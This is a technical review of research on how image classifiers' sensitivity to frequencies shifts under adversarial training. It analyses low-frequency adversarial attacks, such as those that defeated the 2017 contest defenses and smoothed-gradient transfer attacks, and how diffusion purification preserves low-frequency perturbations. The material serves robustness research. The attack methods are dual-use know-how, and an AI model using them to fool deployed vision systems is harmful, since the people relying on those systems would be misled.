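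Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, define a measure that does give shares. They take the Fourier transform $F$ of the loss gradient, which is also the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients because the transform preserves lengths and angles. They then add up the power in each ring around the lowest frequency:

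$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|F(u,v)|^2},$$

where $r(u,v)$ is the distance of a coefficient from the center, rounded to a whole number. They average the result over 1,000 validation images.

Standard CIFAR-10 models were again most sensitive to high frequencies. Standard models trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with 32-pixel images like CIFAR-10's, were most sensitive to low frequencies. Standard ImageNet models were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. After adversarial training, sensitivity peaked at low frequencies on all three datasets and in every architecture tested. This is the most direct evidence that the shift to low frequencies occurs on ImageNet.

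The mid-range peak can be consistent with the finding by Maiya and colleagues that standard ImageNet models react more to low frequencies, because the two measures differ. $P_k$ is a total over each ring, so it grows with the number of coefficients in the ring. On a 224-pixel image, the ring at radius 10 has about 63 coefficients and the ring at radius 60 about 377, so a gradient six times stronger per coefficient at radius 10 would give the two rings equal totals. A model can therefore have a mid-range peak in $P_k$ and still react most strongly per coefficient to low frequencies, which is the property the query formula depends on.

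A different choice of scale explains another apparent contradiction. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* reports that attacked images differ from clean ones mainly in the middle and high frequencies, even when the target is an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. It plots the logarithm of the ratio between the attacked and clean spectra, so the result depends as much on how little energy the photograph has at each frequency as on how much the attack adds. Suppose a photograph has amplitude 100 at a low frequency and 1 at a high one, and an attack adds 2 at the low frequency and 0.5 at the high one. The attack adds four times as much amplitude at the low frequency, but the plot shows a 2% change there and a 50% change at the high frequency.

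### Attacks confined to a band

A band-limited attack measures a model's vulnerability at given frequencies in absolute terms. Maiya and colleagues ran PGD with the gradient masked to one frequency at a time and recorded the accuracy that remained, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the other datasets. Standard CIFAR-10 models were most vulnerable at high frequencies, and adversarially trained ones at low frequencies. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training improved accuracy across the whole spectrum but did not change the overall trend. Attacks on 16 wider bands gave matching results, using a frequency-restricted version of AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks.

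The sign step in these per-pixel attacks moves some of the perturbation's energy outside the intended frequency band. A low-frequency pattern that varies along both axes keeps only about 66% of its energy at the original frequency. Some of the damage from a nominally low-frequency step may therefore come from higher frequencies, especially in a standard CIFAR-10 model that reacts strongly to them.

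*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by measuring Euclidean distances. It measures the margin, the length of the shortest perturbation within a subspace that changes the label. The subspaces are small blocks of DCT coefficients, running from low to high frequencies. The paper approximates the margin in each one with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps toward the nearest boundary, restricted here to that subspace.

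Standard models had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies on ImageNet and MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the margins were much more even across frequencies. To find out whether the data or the architecture caused this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks on the swapped images. A ResNet-50 still reached 68% accuracy on the swapped ImageNet, compared with 76% normally, and its small margins moved to the high frequencies. Convolutional networks evidently rely on whichever frequencies help separate the classes in their training data, and have no fixed preference for low ones.

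CIFAR-10 contains useful high-frequency information, and standard networks rely on it. Removing the high frequencies from the test images cut one network's accuracy from 93% to 27%. A network of the same design, trained only on filtered images, scored about 90% on the originals and was nearly insensitive to high-frequency perturbations. The high-frequency information is therefore helpful but almost dispensable, which may be why adversarial training can suppress its use with a moderate loss of accuracy.

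After adversarial training, the margins rose at all frequencies on all three datasets, and rose most at high ones. Under the linear model, the margin in a block is inversely proportional to the length of the gradient's component there, so a larger proportional rise at high frequencies means a larger $\rho$. This conclusion is safe on CIFAR-10, because the margins were nearly even before adversarial training and the largest absolute rise was therefore also the largest proportional rise. On ImageNet, it depends on whether the rise at high frequencies was largest in proportion or only in absolute length. For example, if a low-frequency margin grew from 1 to 4 and a high-frequency margin grew from 50 to 100, the high-frequency margin would have the larger absolute increase, but the gradient's energy would have shifted toward high frequencies.

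On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the length of the shortest low-frequency attack, even though it made the model more prone to error in the noise test under large random changes in the very lowest frequencies. For designing an attack, the relevant result is the length of the shortest attack.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tracked the perturbations that adversarial training adds to CIFAR-10 images and found that they were mostly low-frequency throughout training, with hardly any high-frequency content, yet the network's margins grew most at high frequencies. They reproduced the effect on artificial data in which either of two directions could separate the classes, one with a simple linear rule and the other with a complicated alternating pattern. Moving the training points slightly along the first direction made the network stop using the second entirely. Small low-frequency changes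 to training images could similarly lead a network to drop its high-frequency features, although the toy experiment can't prove that this happens in CIFAR-10.

### Training on attacks from one band

If a model learns to resist the attacks it is trained on, a designer could choose which frequencies to defend. Maiya and colleagues trained 64 models per dataset, each on attacks confined to a single frequency, and then attacked every model at every frequency. Every model, including those trained on low frequencies, resisted attacks at its training frequency. Training on middle or high frequencies protected a fairly broad range, while training on low frequencies protected a narrower one.

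They then varied how much of the training perturbation was low-frequency:

$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_{LF}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_{HF}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\lambda$ the weight on the low frequencies, and the two gradients contain only the lower and upper halves of the spectrum. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, raising $\lambda$ increased robustness and reduced accuracy on clean images, although on ImageNet robustness dropped sharply at $\lambda = 0.9$. On CIFAR-10 robustness rose at first and then fell steeply. These results fit the gradient maps. An ImageNet model gains little from practice against high-frequency attacks because it has less to lose there, while a CIFAR-10 model left without that practice keeps a serious weakness.

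Maiya and colleagues say their success with low-frequency training contradicts Yin and colleagues, but the conflict is slight. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. Accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though the heat map showed that the model had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves. The experiment showed that matching the spectrum of fog wasn't enough to prepare a model for fog, but it didn't test whether training on low-frequency attacks protects against such attacks.

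### Transformers, robust ImageNet models and CLIP

Most of these measurements used convolutional networks of modest size, and the evidence for vision transformers is mixed. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD at 8/255 and then removed high frequencies from the attacked images. With strong filtering, standard convolutional networks were almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. As the filter let more frequencies through, their accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones even with the strongest filtering, so the lowest frequencies carried part of the attack.

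However, in ImageNet measurements by Krishnamachari and colleagues, a standard vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while the convolutional network InceptionV3 was more sensitive to lower ones. The two studies differ in dataset and in what they measure. An attack computed on the full image and then filtered isn't the best attack on the filtered image, and the filter removes image content along with the perturbation. These results are not enough to conclude that transformers in general react to lower frequencies than convolutional networks.

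Adversarially trained networks gave different results in the filtering test. A ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet classified attacked images less accurately than clean ones even when only low and middle frequencies remained. Accuracy on the attacked images rose to the model's ordinary robust accuracy and did not collapse afterward. The perturbation had shifted into the frequencies that the filter passes, as the CIFAR-10 spectra would suggest.

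In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) plotted the spectra of PGD perturbations for standard and adversarially trained models, scaling each spectrum to run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model relied much less on high frequencies than the standard one. On ImageNet, they compared standard and adversarially trained versions of the ViT-B/16 transformer. The standard version relied less on high frequencies than the standard CIFAR-10 model, but more on middle frequencies than the adversarially trained version.

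The same paper examined the gradients of CIFAR-10 models trained partly on synthetic images from a diffusion model, as the most robust current classifiers are. These models were still most sensitive to low frequencies. Adding a term that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of the diffusion model reduced the gradient overall, especially at low frequencies, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.4% to 64.1%. Better training can therefore reduce the low-frequency weakness, and doesn't always have to raise $\rho$.

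*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence about ImageNet, because it tested clean photographs without an attack. It compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 validation images. On 5,002 of them, only the standard model was right. Removing all frequencies outside a circle of radius 30 lowered its accuracy on those images from 100% to 23.7%. On the 33,071 images that both models classified correctly, the standard model kept 85.1% accuracy under a milder filter of radius 50. This suggests that the standard model uses fine detail that the robust one ignores. But images on which two models disagree are likely to be hard ones, and any change to a hard image can easily cause an error, so some of the drop may be unrelated to frequency.

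CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions from the web, doesn't follow the pattern of the ImageNet classifiers. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that its loss gradient extends well into the middle and high frequencies. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do the damage that high-frequency attacks did at 2/255. *Same Answer, Different Representations* found low-frequency PGD highly effective against vision-language models, but at a budget of 8/255, where a strong attack may succeed in any band. A test that starts above both thresholds would not show the eightfold difference in budget.

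The size of the bands probably explains some of this difference. In one of their tests, the low band covered frequencies 0 to 30. If these are radii on a 224-pixel image, the band holds about 6% of the coefficients. Even if the gradient's energy were spread evenly across frequencies, an attack confined to this band would need a perturbation with about four times the L2 norm of an unrestricted one. A low-frequency query attack on CLIP could still need fewer queries if the low band held more than 6% of the gradient's energy. The reported budgets give little reason to expect that, although per-pixel budgets don't translate exactly into shares of energy.

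The perturbations that fool a network can also shift toward low frequencies without the network becoming much more robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied ImageNet networks trained to match recordings from the human visual cortex, which makes them somewhat harder to attack. Perturbations against the more robust of these networks had more power below 3.5 cycles per image and less between 56 and 112. To test whether this shift caused the robustness, the researchers trained other networks on images in which only the low frequencies kept their structure. This shifted the perturbations much further toward low frequencies than matching the brain recordings had, but improved robustness only modestly.

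The spectrum of the brain-matched networks gained power at the lowest frequencies and between 28 and 56 cycles, but lost power between 7 and 14. A cosine pattern with index $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles, so the 28 by 28 block that Guo and colleagues searched reaches just under 14 cycles along each axis and includes both a range that gained power and one that lost it. Knowing that a model "relies more on low frequencies" is therefore not enough to tell whether $\rho$ has risen for the subspace that a particular attack uses.

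### Where the shift occurs

| Dataset | Standard model | After multi-step adversarial training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Even or high | Clearly low | Yin and colleagues; Maiya and colleagues; Krishnamachari and colleagues |
| SVHN | Already low | Low | Krishnamachari and colleagues |
| MNIST | Already low | Margins grow most at high frequencies | Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | Low to middle | More concentrated | Maiya and colleagues |
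| ImageNet | Low to middle per coefficient; middle in ring totals | Low | Maiya and colleagues; Krishnamachari and colleagues; Huang and colleagues (2026) |

The training method affects a classifier's frequency spectrum more than the architecture does. Architecture affects the spectrum before adversarial training, particularly for transformers, but adversarial training moved it toward low frequencies in both convolutional networks and transformers. Gaussian noise augmentation shifts the spectrum only slightly in the gradient measurements by Krishnamachari and colleagues, despite its large effect on the heat maps. The evidence for a strong shift comes from multi-step adversarial training and its close variants. That evidence doesn't cover ensemble adversarial training, so the model that Sharma and colleagues attacked may have a spectrum closer to that of a model with standard training.

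Adversarial training raises $\rho$ most clearly on CIFAR-10, where the images are so small that restricting the search to low frequencies can save few queries. The restriction could save far more queries on ImageNet, but standard ImageNet classifiers already react more strongly to low frequencies, so adversarial training has less room to raise $\rho$.

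## Gradient attacks on the defenses that won the 2017 and 2018 contests

In the linear model, a filter that removes high frequencies reduces the effect of an unrestricted grey-box attack by almost half but does not weaken a low-frequency attack. Sharma and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on real defenses, using the preprocessors from the top four entries in the 2017 NeurIPS contest.

The contest received 107 defenses, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. Kurakin and colleagues describe how the organizers ran the attacks on 5,000 unpublished images, choosing the perturbation budget for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They scored each defense by its accuracy over all attacks. Their baseline, an ensemble adversarially trained network with no preprocessor, scored 77.3%, and the top four defenses scored between 91.2% and 95.3%. The organizers noted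 a weakness in the case for denoising, which is that perturbations look like high-frequency noise to people, but blurring them often reveals a significant low-frequency part.

### The four preprocessors

The winning team trained a network $D_w$ to estimate the perturbation in an attacked image, and subtracted the estimate:

$$\hat{x} = x^{adv} - D_w(x^{adv}), \qquad L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1.$$

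Here $f_l$ is the output of a late layer of the classifier. A denoiser trained to match pixels can leave a small residue that grows as it passes through the classifier, and this loss penalizes the residue after it has grown. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, the training images came from 14 kinds of attack, all at 16/255, and most were iterated attacks on groups of models. The methods the team names in the contest report, the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version, search all frequencies.

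The second-place entry averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns of resizing and padding. The third-place entry used geometric changes, including shifts and zooms, and the fourth-place entry used median smoothing.

Sharma and colleagues placed each preprocessor in front of the same ensemble adversarially trained network. This isolates what each preprocessor adds, but it means they didn't attack the entries as submitted. The winning entry, for instance, averaged four networks, each with its own denoiser.

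### The attack and its controls

Sharma and colleagues used the momentum iterative method, which had won both attack tracks in 2017. It keeps a running sum $g$ of normalized gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_1}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \frac{\epsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}),$$

where $J$ is the loss, $T$ the number of steps and $\mu$ the weight on earlier gradients. Directions that recur from step to step build up in the sum, while those that appear once tend to fade. This makes the perturbation less dependent on quirks of the model on which the attacker computes it, and so more likely to transfer.

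In the low-frequency version, the gradient passes through the frequency mask too, so the attack in effect smooths the gradient before taking its sign. A final mask then removes the fine detail that the sign operation puts back.

The tests used 1,000 images from the contest's development set. Untargeted attacks had a budget of 16/255 and ran for either one or ten steps. Targeted attacks had a budget of 32/255 and ran for ten steps. The low mask kept the lowest 256, 128, 64 or 32 of the 299 rows and columns.

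Three control masks kept the same number of coefficients as the low mask. At the 128 setting, the high mask kept everything outside roughly the lowest 270 by 270 block. The middle mask kept an L-shaped band between about rows and columns 191 and 230. The random mask kept about 29 rows and 29 columns chosen at random, and its results were averaged over three draws. The low mask beat all three controls in every setting, so its success doesn't come merely from having fewer numbers to search over. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and enlarging it, gave results much like the low mask's, so the choice of transform doesn't explain the success either.

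The controls don't show where in the spectrum the benefit stops, because the middle mask starts well above the lowest frequencies and no mask at this setting isolates the coefficients between rows 128 and 191.

### Results with the preprocessors in place

The table gives success rates in percent for the unrestricted attack and for the low-frequency attack at the 128 setting. The attacker computed each perturbation on the bare ensemble network, except in the first row, where the undefended network NASNet was both source and target.

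| Target | One step: unrestricted | One step: low | Ten steps: unrestricted | Ten steps: low | Targeted: unrestricted | Targeted: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended NASNet | 49 | 42 | 98 | 98 | 64 | 64 |
| Ensemble network alone | 11 | 43 | 96 | 94 | 42 | 56 |
| With trained denoiser | 7.8 | 44 | 33 | 94 | 0 | 56 |
| With resizing and padding | 6.9 | 29 | 38 | 77 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| With geometric changes | 8.6 | 30 | 41 | 75 | 0 | 4.7 |
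| With median smoothing | 29 | 38 | 46 | 91 | 0 | 33 |

The winning denoiser cut the success rate of the ten-step unrestricted attack from 96% to 33%, but the low-frequency attack succeeded 94% of the time with or without it. Even targeted attacks succeeded equally often either way. This is strong evidence that a denoiser trained on ordinary attacks doesn't remove low-frequency perturbations.

The other preprocessors did provide some protection, so RBC Borealis overstates the study's findings when it says that the top four defenses "provide no robustness benefit" against low-frequency perturbations. Resizing and geometric changes reduced the untargeted success rate from 94% to about 76%, and the targeted rate from 56% to about 5%. These operations displace the perturbation relative to the picture without filtering it out. This disrupts targeted attacks more easily than untargeted ones, which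 succeed with any wrong label.

Median smoothing is closer to a true low-pass filter, yet it also lowered the targeted rate, from 56% to 33%. One reason may be that the 128 setting allows frequencies that are not very low. Its finest pattern completes a cycle in fewer than five pixels, and a median filter a few pixels wide can distort it.

Since these are grey-box attacks, the attacker benefits from the frequency restriction without knowing anything about the defense. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) note in *CAAD 2018*, a report on the follow-up contest, that white-box attacks had already broken both the denoiser and the random resizing. An attacker who can optimize through the defense doesn't need a frequency restriction to beat it, but the restriction makes up for much of the missing information when the attacker can't.

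### Why the restriction helps a white-box attacker at all

Restricting the attack to low frequencies raised one-step success against the bare ensemble network from 11% to 43% and targeted success from 42% to 56%. This contradicts the linear model, under which restricting an attack can't help unless there is a filter to get past.

The unrestricted attack could have found the same low-frequency perturbations, so it does worse only when its search fails. With ten untargeted steps the search mostly succeeds, and the low-frequency attack's advantage disappears (96% against 94%). Sharma and colleagues therefore describe low-frequency perturbations as more "iteration efficient" against this network. The benefit they measured in the white-box setting is speed, which doesn't show that the network is more vulnerable to low frequencies than to the full spectrum.

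A distorted loss surface, of the kind that Tramèr and colleagues found after one-step training, could explain the failed search. Ensemble training was supposed to prevent this, but a network that resists 89% of one-step attacks and only 4% of ten-step attacks may still have the problem to some degree. Smoothing the gradient averages it over neighboring pixels, which could cancel some of the distortion. Median smoothing gives a further hint, because adding it *raised* the success of the one-step unrestricted attack from 11% to 29%. If the network's resistance depended on a misleading gradient close to the original image, moving the image a little could undo it. (The filter might also simply make the network less accurate on clean images.)

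Sharma and colleagues offer a different explanation, that adversarial training left the low frequencies unprotected. The two explanations are compatible but imply different results for better-trained models. If the cause is a distorted gradient, training on multi-step attacks should remove most of the one-step advantage, whereas the advantage should persist if low frequencies are inherently hard to defend.

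### Transfer between models

For the transfer attacks, Sharma and colleagues computed perturbations on four sets of source models and tested them on NASNet, on the ensemble network, and on the ensemble network with each preprocessor in front of it. The table gives the percentage of untargeted attacks that succeeded after ten steps. The first figure in each cell is for the unrestricted attack and the second is for the low-frequency attack.

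| Source | Undefended NASNet | Ensemble network | Ensemble network with preprocessor (mean of four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard network | 30, 27 | 9, 18 | 10, 18 |
| Three standard networks | 70, 65 | 18, 46 | 21, 45 |
| One adversarially trained network | 7.9, 39 | 7.8, 37 | 6.8, 36 |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 19, 62 | 13, 60 | 13, 57 |

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies tripled the average success rate across all 20 pairs with a defended target, from about 13% to 39%. It slightly reduced success between standard networks. Sharma and colleagues conclude that low-frequency perturbations exploit weaknesses in the defenses and are not generally superior.

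Restricting the attack to low frequencies also raised success against the undefended NASNet from 19% to 62% when the source models were adversarially trained. The restriction therefore helps when either the source or the target is adversarially trained. A plausible explanation is that adversarially trained networks share most of their weaknesses with other networks in the low frequencies, so an attack that transfers between an adversarially trained network and a standard one, in either direction, has to use those frequencies. Two standard networks also share weaknesses at other frequencies, which a restricted attack can't exploit.

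Targeted transfer remained very difficult. Low-frequency attacks produced the chosen label on a defended target in 1.6% of cases on average and 5.4% for the best pair, while the unrestricted attack almost never did.

### The opposite result on CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had multi-step adversarial training. They used ten steps of PGD at 8/255 on 1,000 test images. The white-box success rate was 54.6% with all 32 rows and columns of coefficients, 48.1% with 24, 46.4% with 16, 37.0% with 8 and 26.5% with 4.

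Perturbations computed on another adversarially trained network showed the same decline, from 38.1% with all frequencies to 20.0% with 4 rows and columns. Perturbations computed on a standard network stayed between 14.0% and 14.4%, whatever the mask, barely above the target network's 12.9% error on clean images.

Sharma and colleagues argue that the difference comes from image size, because a 32-pixel image lacks the rich frequency spectrum of a large photograph. This explanation is hard to reconcile with what Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found, which is that standard CIFAR-10 networks depend heavily on high frequencies.

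The experiments differed in more than image size. The CIFAR-10 network also had stronger training and faced half the budget. Its white-box result isn't clearly an exception, because with ten untargeted steps the low-frequency restriction gave no benefit on ImageNet either. The results differed more when attacks were transferred from three standard networks: the restriction raised success against the ImageNet ensemble network from 18% to 46% but changed nothing on CIFAR-10. Multi-step training, small images, or both could explain this difference.

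The same figures are also evidence that the CIFAR-10 network remains sensitive to low frequencies. The success rates appear to include images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Subtracting the 12.9% clean error leaves 41.7 percentage points for the full attack and 24.1 for the attack with 8 rows and columns. The attack restricted to one sixteenth of the coefficients therefore causes more than half as much added error as the full attack. This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that perturbations for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model were mostly low-frequency.

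### Are defended models "roughly as vulnerable" as undefended ones?

The paper's best-known claim is that defended ImageNet models are "roughly as vulnerable" to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones, and the white-box results support it. The low-frequency attack fooled NASNet on 42% of images in one step and 98% in ten, compared with 43% and 94% for the ensemble network. Targeted success differed a little more, at 64% for NASNet and 56% for the ensemble.

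In the transfer results, whether the claim holds depends on the source networks. With adversarially trained sources, the success rates on the two targets are nearly equal, at 62% and 60% for the larger set. With standard sources, the attacks fooled the ensemble network about 30% less often than NASNet, according to the relative differences that Sharma and colleagues plot. The rates for adversarially trained sources may be close partly because two of the three networks in the larger set had the same kind of ensemble training as the target.

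The two networks were also about equally vulnerable when the attack was not restricted to low frequencies. In the ten-step white-box test, the unrestricted attack fooled them on 98% and 96% of images. The ensemble network therefore had almost no robustness for a low-frequency attack to remove when the attacker had its gradients and could take ten steps. In the contest, its accuracy against its worst opponent was only 1.9%. The paper argues that the apparent robustness of ImageNet defenses relied on perturbations being high-frequency, but this network's apparent robustness relied at least as much on attackers taking one step or having no access to its gradients.

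NASNet and the ensemble network also have different architectures, so the difference between them isn't purely an effect of adversarial training. The attack used the largest budget in the contest, at which low-frequency perturbations are visible and unrestricted ones aren't. The picture stays recognizable, so a wrong label is still an error by the classifier. But a comparison at equal visibility would have to give the low-frequency attack a smaller budget, and it is unknown how much of its advantage would remain.

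The claim is therefore fair for one type of network under strong attack, but not for adversarial training in general. Sharma and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiment is evidence against the broader claim.

### The 2018 contest and smoothed gradients

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) 2018 followed nearly the same rules as the 2017 contest, but with a fixed budget of 32/255 and one second of computing time per image instead of five. Sharma and colleagues (2019) describe their smoothed-gradient attack as the winner. According to the contest report by Sharma and colleagues (2018), the team won both attack tracks but used smoothing only in the targeted one.

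Their winning untargeted attack was a neural network trained in advance to turn clean images into adversarial ones. Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, also used a trained generator and took second place in the untargeted track. The winning generator fooled the complete 2017 denoiser entry on every development image by erasing detailed texture and adding jigsaw-like patterns, which made classifiers label images "jigsaw puzzle" whatever they showed. The report includes no frequency measurements of these patterns, so the untargeted win isn't evidence for low-frequency attacks.

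For the targeted attacks, the team blurred the momentum attack's gradient with a Gaussian filter at each step and computed the perturbation on five networks, four of them adversarially trained. They compared this with randomly resizing and padding the image before computing each gradient, which makes the attack less specific to the source models. The table gives the targeted success rate, in percent, on 1,000 development images.

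| Attack | Steps | Undefended NASNet | 2017 denoiser entry | 2017 resizing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 10 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Momentum only | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.84 |
| With random resizing | 10 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 17.6 |
| With random resizing | 1,000 | 71.5 | 68.9 | 90.5 |
| With smoothed gradient | 10 | 29.6 | 62.9 | 45.3 |
| With both | 10 | 45.9 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

Smoothing raised success against the denoiser from zero to 62.9% with the same number of steps, and barely reduced success on the source networks. These tests fill a gap left by the 2019 experiments because they used the winning 2017 entry with all four of its networks. However, the attack had an advantage over a pure transfer attack, since the denoiser and resizing entries both contained networks that it could differentiate. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about the contests in general, saying that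 attackers could guess which classifiers the defenders would use because few teams had the resources to train their own.

Smoothing raised targeted success on NASNet from 0.12% to 29.6%, even though NASNet was not among the source networks. Targeted transfer therefore doesn't always fail as it did in the 2019 paper. That paper's low-frequency attack reached 10% on NASNet with the same budget and number of steps, but with three source networks instead of five.

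Random resizing also defeated the denoiser, given 1,000 steps, so low-frequency attacks aren't the only ones that work against it. Resizing may also work by blurring the gradient, because it shifts the image slightly each time, and averaging gradients over slightly shifted copies blurs them. If that is why resizing works, smoothing produces the same effect in a single operation. The contest report doesn't test this explanation, and calls the effectiveness of smoothing "not well-understood".

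Smoothing did not defeat the team's own defense, which kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value and passed the result to five adversarially trained networks. The smoothed attack produced its target label on just 0.04% of images, although an ordinary untargeted momentum attack still caused misclassification on 60.4%.

Later transfer attacks confirmed that the 2017 defenses are weak, but provide less evidence about the role of frequency. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports an average success rate of 90.3% against six defenses, including the top three 2017 entries. The attack combines several techniques, including smoothing the gradient with a fixed kernel. It outperformed an earlier attack by 14.7 percentage points, but that attack used the same kernel, so the improvement must come from something else. *SmoothFool* (Dabouei,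 2020) also reports that smoother perturbations defeat denoising defenses and transfer better between classifiers.

### Feature denoising and stronger adversarial training

The defense that won in 2018 filters inside the network. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, observed that a perturbation too small to notice in the pixels causes strong activity in irrelevant parts of the network's feature maps, the grids of values that its layers compute from the image. They inserted blocks that replace each position's features with a weighted average over all positions:

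$$y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j,$$

where $f$ gives more weight to positions with similar features and $\mathcal{C}$ normalizes the weights. A learned layer then adjusts the result and adds it back to the original features, so that the network can decide how much filtering to apply.

Xie and colleagues trained the whole network on 30-step PGD attacks with perturbations limited to 16/255. This training was far more demanding than that used for the 2017 defenses, and took 52 hours on 128 graphics processors for the version without denoising blocks. Under targeted white-box attacks with the same limit, the network with four denoising blocks was 55.7% accurate after 10 attack steps and 42.6% accurate after 2,000. The attacker could differentiate through the blocks, so the result doesn't depend on hiding the filter.

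Most of this robustness came from the training. Without any denoising blocks, the same architecture kept 52.5% and 39.2% accuracy. The training also accounted for most of the robustness in a test against the five best attacks from 2017 at 32/255, where an image counted as correct only if the network withstood all five. The network without blocks scored 43.1%, adding four blocks raised that to 46.4%, and the winning 2017 denoiser scored 0.04%. Blocks that averaged only over neighboring positions, which most resemble ordinary smoothing filters, did no better than blocks with no filter.

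In the 2018 contest, a larger version scored 50.6% under the same all-or-nothing rule against 48 attacks. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other entry scored below 10%. If the 48 included the winning smoothed-gradient attack, the network classified at least half the images correctly despite it. But that attack used source networks with weaker training, and it may have failed only because it transferred poorly. A white-box low-frequency attack would be a better test, but none seems to have been published for a feature-denoising network. The result is hard to guess, because a smooth perturbation of the pixels needn't cause smooth changes in the features, and the denoising blocks may or may not remove the changes it causes.

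This gap matters for the 2019 claim about "state-of-the-art" ImageNet defenses because Sharma and colleagues attacked models that represented the best of 2017. They cited feature denoising, which was already public and much more robust, but did not test it.

Maiya and colleagues come closest to supplying the missing test. They found that adversarial training on ImageNet improves robustness across the spectrum, including at low frequencies. Their ImageNet model was trained with a variant of multi-step training that takes less compute, and their attacks used a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the budget in the 2019 experiments. Their finding is compatible with the 2019 result, in which ensemble training on one-step attacks, a weaker defense, left a network vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations at 16/255. A model can be well protected at the smaller budget and still fail at the larger one,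 so their finding doesn't show that multi-step training would have stopped the 2019 attack.

Sharma and colleagues left open whether low-frequency perturbations are intrinsically hard to defend against or are just rarely sampled by the attacks used in training. Maiya and colleagues trained models on low-frequency attacks, and those models resisted such attacks, which favors the second explanation at small budgets. Settling the question at a budget of 16/255 would require using the same masks to attack two ImageNet networks of the same architecture, one with ensemble training and one with multi-step training.

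## Gradient attacks on diffusion purifiers

The denoiser that won in 2017 was trained on attacked images, so it may have failed to remove low-frequency perturbations because its training attacks contained few of them. A diffusion purifier can't fail for that reason, because its diffusion model trains only on natural images. But it may still leave these perturbations in place because they resemble the broad, gentle shading that is normal in photographs.

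### What noise and denoising do to each frequency

DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) purifies an attacked image before classification by mixing it with noise, in proportions set by the diffusion time $t^*$, and then removing the noise in many small steps. The usual settings are $t^* = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10 and $t^* = 0.15$ on ImageNet.

With the standard noise schedule, $\alpha(0.15) \approx 0.79$. Diffusion models scale brightness to run from −1 to 1, so one unit is 127.5 of the usual brightness levels. Relative to the original image, the added noise therefore has a standard deviation of

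$$\sigma = 127.5\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} \approx 66 \text{ levels},$$

far more than a typical perturbation of 4 or 8 levels. The DCT preserves lengths and angles, so the noise has this same standard deviation in every coefficient.

To illustrate how a photograph's power falls with frequency, suppose that a coefficient at distance $r$ from the top-left corner of the DCT grid has a typical size of $5{,}000/r$ levels. For a 256-pixel image, this gives the pixels a standard deviation of about 65 levels, which is plausible for a photograph. If the coefficients are also independent and Gaussian, the best possible denoiser multiplies each noisy coefficient by

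$$\frac{P_r}{P_r+\sigma^2}, \qquad P_r = \left(\frac{5{,}000}{r}\right)^2.$$

A perturbation in that coefficient is multiplied by the same factor, which is 0.997 at $r=4$, 0.88 at $r=28$, 0.36 at $r=100$ and 0.12 at $r=200$.

An attacker could add a smooth cosine pattern that completes two cycles across one color channel and changes no pixel by more than 8 levels. All its energy is in a single coefficient of about 1,450 levels at $r=4$, which is 22 times the noise. Purification leaves 99.7% of the pattern's amplitude. If the attacker instead spreads the same energy evenly over all 65,536 coefficients, each changes by only 5.7 levels, less than a tenth of the noise, and the denoiser leaves about 6% of the energy.

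The noise hides both patterns equally well. A detector given the patterns in advance would find them equally easily, because they have the same total energy. The difference comes from the image statistics the denoiser has learned. At $r=4$, a coefficient of 1,450 levels is close to the typical size of 1,250, so the denoiser treats the perturbation as part of the picture.

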